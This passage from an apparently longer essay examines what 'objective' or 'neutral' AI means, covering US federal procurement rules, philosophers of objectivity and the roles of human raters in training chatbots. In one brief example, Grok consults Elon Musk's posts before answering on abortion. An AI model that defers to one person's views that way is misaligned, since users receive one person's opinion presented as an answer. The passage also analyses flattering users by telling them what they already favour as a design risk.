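One of the order's complaints, that an image generator changed the race of popes and Vikings, is fair because the images were historically inaccurate. But the order names only one ideology, and it counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among that ideology's concepts. Researchers can test whether employers treat identical applications differently by race. A model that accurately reported their results would satisfy the first principle but might still look suspect under the second. A critic at Tech Policy Press argued that the policy redefines neutrality "through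 a political lens", which seems right about the order's choice of examples.

The Office of Management and Budget's later guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which agencies must follow, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

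The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft, and that its "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points. A revised clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as an interim policy, which the agency can withdraw or turn into a formal rule after another round of public comment. According to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors now have to make only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend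 its use at any time.

The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a 20 October memo calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplies contract language that each department can adapt. The order therefore still stands, but what a company must promise depends on which agency is buying.

None of this binds the products companies sell to the public, though a large customer can still influence them. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign. OpenAI denied that its early 2025 rule changes were a response to the administration, according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral*.

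### Five meanings of "objective"

These promises use "objective" and "neutral" in several senses, and a model can be objective in one sense without being objective in another.

| Meaning | What it would require when someone asks for a tobacco business plan |
|---|---|
| True to the facts | The tax rules and costs are correct |
| Free of values | Nobody's idea of good or bad affects the answer |
| Even-handed | An anti-smoking charity gets equally good help with its plan |
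| Representative | The answer raises ethics as often as the public would want |
| Open to criticism | Cancer doctors and tobacco farmers can challenge the rule behind the answer, and the developer has to respond |

Anthropic's test measures the third of these and gives little information about the first, since a model could mislead both parties equally. The senses can also conflict. A model that gave equal time to people who think the moon landing was faked would be even-handed but misleading. Members of the American public who wrote rules for a model asked for impartiality, which made its answers slightly less representative of American opinion polls.

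Freedom from values is the hardest kind of objectivity to achieve, even when every statement is true. In the October 2025 version of its rule document, OpenAI (2025) describes a user asking for scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, by ethnicity and parents' education. The approved answer gives the figures and adds that a complex mix of factors influences them, including socioeconomic status and access to good schools. The addition is sensible because readers can easily draw bad inferences from averages alone. But somebody decided to include it and chose which two factors to name, and another editor could have chosen differently without stating anything false.

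### Views from nowhere and from somewhere

The ideal of neutrality is most often called the "view from nowhere," after the philosopher Thomas Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel treats objectivity as a matter of degree, with a view becoming more objective as it depends less on its holder's makeup and position. For example, "this water is at 45°C" is more objective than "this water feels hot," which depends on the speaker's hand. People can keep making their views more objective, but Nagel argues that they never leave their own standpoint entirely, and that a fully detached description would omit some real things, such as what an experience feels like.

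Donna Haraway was more suspicious of the ideal. In the essay *Situated Knowledges* (1988), she calls the pretence of seeing everything from no particular position "the god trick". She argues that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and that people can be held to account for their claims only if they admit where they stand. She also rejects relativism and warns against assuming that oppressed people automatically see clearly. Her criticism applies quite well to chatbots, which tend to present contested judgements in the same calm tone as facts such as boiling points, without indicating whose judgements they are.

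Sandra Harding's *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) explains why careful people can miss their own assumptions. Ordinary scientific checks expose values that differ among researchers, because somebody objects, but they miss values that the whole group shares. Harding's remedy, "strong objectivity", is to examine the researchers as critically as the thing they study, starting from the lives of people the group leaves out.

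Automated tests of political bias are vulnerable to this problem. When Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time and with another Claude model 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the models apply the standard consistently, but they may share an assumption that the human graders disagreed about. The models did sometimes differ. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 accepted some pairs as even-handed even though one answer, which sounded helpful and neutral, hadn't engaged with the request.

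In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino treats objectivity as a property of a community rather than of a person or a statement. A community is more objective the better it meets four conditions: it has public places for criticism, it shares standards that critics can appeal to, it changes its beliefs in response to criticism, and it treats qualified members as intellectual equals. OpenAI does fairly well on the first three, since it publishes its Model Spec, invites comments and has revised the document in response. It fails the fourth because only its employees can approve a change. The federal rules are weaker still, because the Office of Management and Budget's guidance lets a vendor meet the user-feedback requirement with "a general inbox", and nobody has to act on what arrives there.

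Harding and Longino wrote mainly about science, where an experiment can disprove a belief that every researcher shares. No experiment can show that the tobacco company's founder should have received a lecture, so criticism from other people is almost the only check on that judgment.

### Whether a narrow origin makes an answer biased

The usual argument against claims of objectivity has two premises and a conclusion:

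1. A model's outputs depend on choices that people made.
2. Those people are a narrow group.
3. Therefore the outputs are not objective.

The first premise is true, and controlled experiments have shown the effect of several such choices. The second is partly true. Most leading companies are American, and highly educated people do much of the work. But the InstructGPT raters came mostly from outside the West, and there is little public information about who writes the rules.

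The conclusion doesn't follow, because where a claim comes from doesn't determine whether it is true. A model built entirely by Californians can still be right that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. The same reasoning would also discredit every encyclopaedia, and the academics who make this argument, since they are a narrow and highly educated group themselves.

The origin of an answer matters as evidence, however. If a process would have produced the same answer whether or not that answer was true, the answer gives nobody a reason to believe it. When Grok searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about abortion, the user learned what Musk thought but not whether he was right.

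A better version of the argument would apply only where other people would have chosen differently and no independent check can settle who is right.

| | An independent check exists | No independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Others would choose the same | The capital of Mongolia | Whether slavery is wrong |
| Others would choose differently | Whether the moon landing was faked | Whether to lecture the tobacco company's founder |

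The argument is strongest in the bottom right cell. Claims in the bottom left cell can be checked, so people should check them instead of counting who believes what. The dispute over Indigenous medicine partly belongs there. Sometimes nobody runs the check, as with the false account of a wedding custom, and the narrow workforce is then to blame for the factual error.

The claim in the top right cell is weaker than it looks. The A.V. Club reports that under OpenAI's rules ChatGPT will still call slavery and genocide wrong. Almost any group of developers would write that rule today, but American developers in 1850 might well have listed slavery as a controversial topic on which a model should stay neutral.

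People also disagree about which moral questions are settled. Anthropic's training traits list abortion rights, gun control and immigration among the topics on which Claude should offer no opinion. Someone who thinks abortion is the killing of a child and someone who thinks it is a basic right could both object that the question has a right answer, as the question of slavery does. The company chose to have Claude stay neutral on these topics, though that may still be the best policy.

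### What each role requires of raters

A narrow pool of raters causes different kinds of harm depending on the raters' role. The philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the developers' judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who hold authority as representatives of the public. He also separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
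|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Usually error, which developers can overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Somebody is wrong, and a majority vote may help |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Part of the finding, so record the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | A real conflict that needs a fair procedure |

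A company that wants its own judgement copied would expect to hire people who resemble its staff. Coyne thinks this is legitimate for matters of style, because a company has a reasonable interest in how its product's answers sound. Copying the company's judgement also makes it clear who is responsible when an answer causes harm.

Authority is much harder to establish. One contractor has no right to decide how a chatbot used by millions of people behaves. Coyne thinks a group could acquire some authority if the company selected it randomly and representatively and agreed to be bound by its decisions, which companies seldom do.

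Raters can't represent the public if a company removes those who disagree with its developers. The company could still advertise the rest as representative and point to them when someone objected to an answer. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", in which an organisation appears to hand over responsibility for decisions it still controls. Claims of objectivity carry the same risk because they obscure the company's responsibility for its choices.

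### Boiling water, a rude remark and abortion

If a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, the answer is about 100°C, and the raters' role is to provide evidence about that fact. A pool made up entirely of Americans might prefer 212°F, which would change how the model expresses the answer but not its accuracy. Because a skewed pool does almost no harm here, making it representative would improve the answer very little.

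On harder factual questions, using a representative group of raters can even reduce accuracy. If five raters judge independently and each is right 90% of the time, a majority of them is right about 99% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because most people share a misconception, the majority is right about 32% of the time. The general public could easily share a misconception about the dose of a medicine, and the remedy is to recruit pharmacists and check their answers.

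Next, suppose the user asks whether it is rude to greet an aunt with "You've put on weight". Whether a remark is rude depends on what people take offence at, so here the raters provide evidence about a community's views, and a skewed pool reduces accuracy. Suppose 80% of people in community X find the greeting rude, but only 20% in community Y do. In a pool that is 90% X, 74% of raters would find it rude, which is badly wrong for Y. In an evenly divided pool, the figure would be 50%, which is wrong for both communities.

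A representative rater pool therefore corrects the answer only if the developer keeps each community's results separate and the model determines which aunt the user means. These numbers are invented, and the gaps between them are larger than rating studies usually find.

The user's last question is whether abortion should be legal. Its factual parts, such as what the law is in Poland or how risky the procedure is, need lawyers and doctors. The rest has no independent check. Coyne thinks evidence is the wrong role for raters when reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter. That leaves extension or authority, and he favours authority for political controversies.

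On a question such as whether abortion should be legal, a skewed pool of raters would damage the legitimacy of a model's answer. It might also shift millions of people's opinions towards those of a small group, though that depends on how persuasive chatbots are. A representative pool could restore the legitimacy but wouldn't make the answer correct. A majority in favour of legal abortion shows what most people want, but it gives the minority no reason to think they are wrong about the ethics.

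It would be more sensible to have the pool decide whether a model should give an opinion on the question, set out the arguments or decline to answer. Someone would still have to decide whom the pool represents. A random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would include roughly 40 Americans and 180 Indians, and few Americans would accept its authority over what a chatbot tells them about American law.

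Coyne would also let a representative body decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 American election or refuse to answer. This is less convincing, because the question has a checkable answer and a public vote to withhold it would put representation ahead of truth.

### Objections to representation as the remedy

Majorities can be wrong about facts, as the medicine example shows, and they can also be illiberal. A globally representative pool might well vote for a chatbot that condemns homosexuality. Supporters of representation can reply that no democracy gives its majority unlimited power, and Coyne agrees that raters' discretion may need limits. A company could exempt basic rights from any vote. This is a good reply, but somebody has to decide which rights to exempt, and at the moment that would be the company's staff, so the developers' values would still shape the chatbot.

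Averaging can also hide the judgments of minorities. If 5% of people recognise a word as an insult because it is aimed at them, a perfectly proportional pool will vote that the word is harmless. A pool of 20 randomly chosen raters has about a 12% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the population. These problems count against proportional pools and majority votes more than against including people. When the question is who would be harmed, Coyne draws on Harding's tradition to argue for diversity over proportion, because people in a given position can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. Developers can recruit extra raters from small groups and keep their judgments separate. Fleisig (2026), in *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations*, similarly treats disagreement among users as useful information for training and testing models.

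Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that one model can't satisfy everyone, and sometimes a public has no collective preference to satisfy. Suppose three equally large groups rank three replies to the tobacco request:

- The first group prefers plain help, then help with an ethical note, then a refusal.
- The second prefers the ethical note, then a refusal, then plain help.
- The third prefers a refusal, then plain help, then the note, because its members hate being preached at by something that is going to help anyway.

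Two-thirds of people prefer plain help to the note, two-thirds prefer the note to a refusal, and two-thirds prefer a refusal to plain help. So whichever reply the model gives, most people would have preferred the same alternative. Social choice theorists have known about such cycles since the eighteenth century.

A reward model trained on these votes would give all three replies the same score, because each wins and loses equally often. Under the tuning formula, equal scores leave the base model's probabilities unchanged. The pretraining text would therefore still determine the answer, even though the company had consulted a perfectly representative public.

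Defenders of representation can reply that elections don't satisfy everyone either, and that people often accept a result they dislike if the procedure was fair. This argument works better for governments than for chatbots, because a country can have many chatbots but only one government.

### Alternatives to a single representative answer

One option is to present several views, which Anthropic wants Claude to do where people lack an empirical or moral consensus. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. These figures are low partly because many of the requests were for persuasive essays or jokes. Presenting several views makes sense for the abortion question but not for the one about the boiling point. Somebody also has to choose which views to include, and the two familiar American positions on abortion would be little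 use to an Indian student whose class is debating sex-selective abortion.

Models could instead adapt to each user. This is the best solution for judging whether a remark is rude, where the right answer varies from place to place, provided the model asks where the user lives. Models that guess tend to stereotype. Adapting is riskier for facts and politics, because it becomes flattery if the model gives every user the answer they already favour. OpenAI's requirement that users explicitly ask for a change of factual stance helps, because they at least know they asked for it.

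If many organisations built models, each group's choices would matter less. Users could compare answers, and a Swiss or Singaporean developer could openly serve a particular public. But comparing answers requires using more than one model, and people may just pick the one that agrees with them. The models might also differ less than expected, because regional developers often build on the same few base models, whose values can survive later training.

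Disclosing whose judgements went into a model is easy and compatible with other measures, though it doesn't change the model's answers. It would do what Haraway asked for and give the critics that Longino's account relies on something to examine. The executive order already accepts disclosure as a way to comply, but it yields limited information. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to send feedback. If an agency wants more, the Office of Management and Budget suggests asking about system prompts, bias tests and any training work done outside the United States, including where it was done.

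That last item would presumably show that raters worked in Kenya or the Philippines. Neither list includes how the company selected raters, what instructions it gave them or what it did when they disagreed. Those details would show which of Coyne's roles the raters had, and so whether the company was entitled to call the result the public's judgement or only its own.
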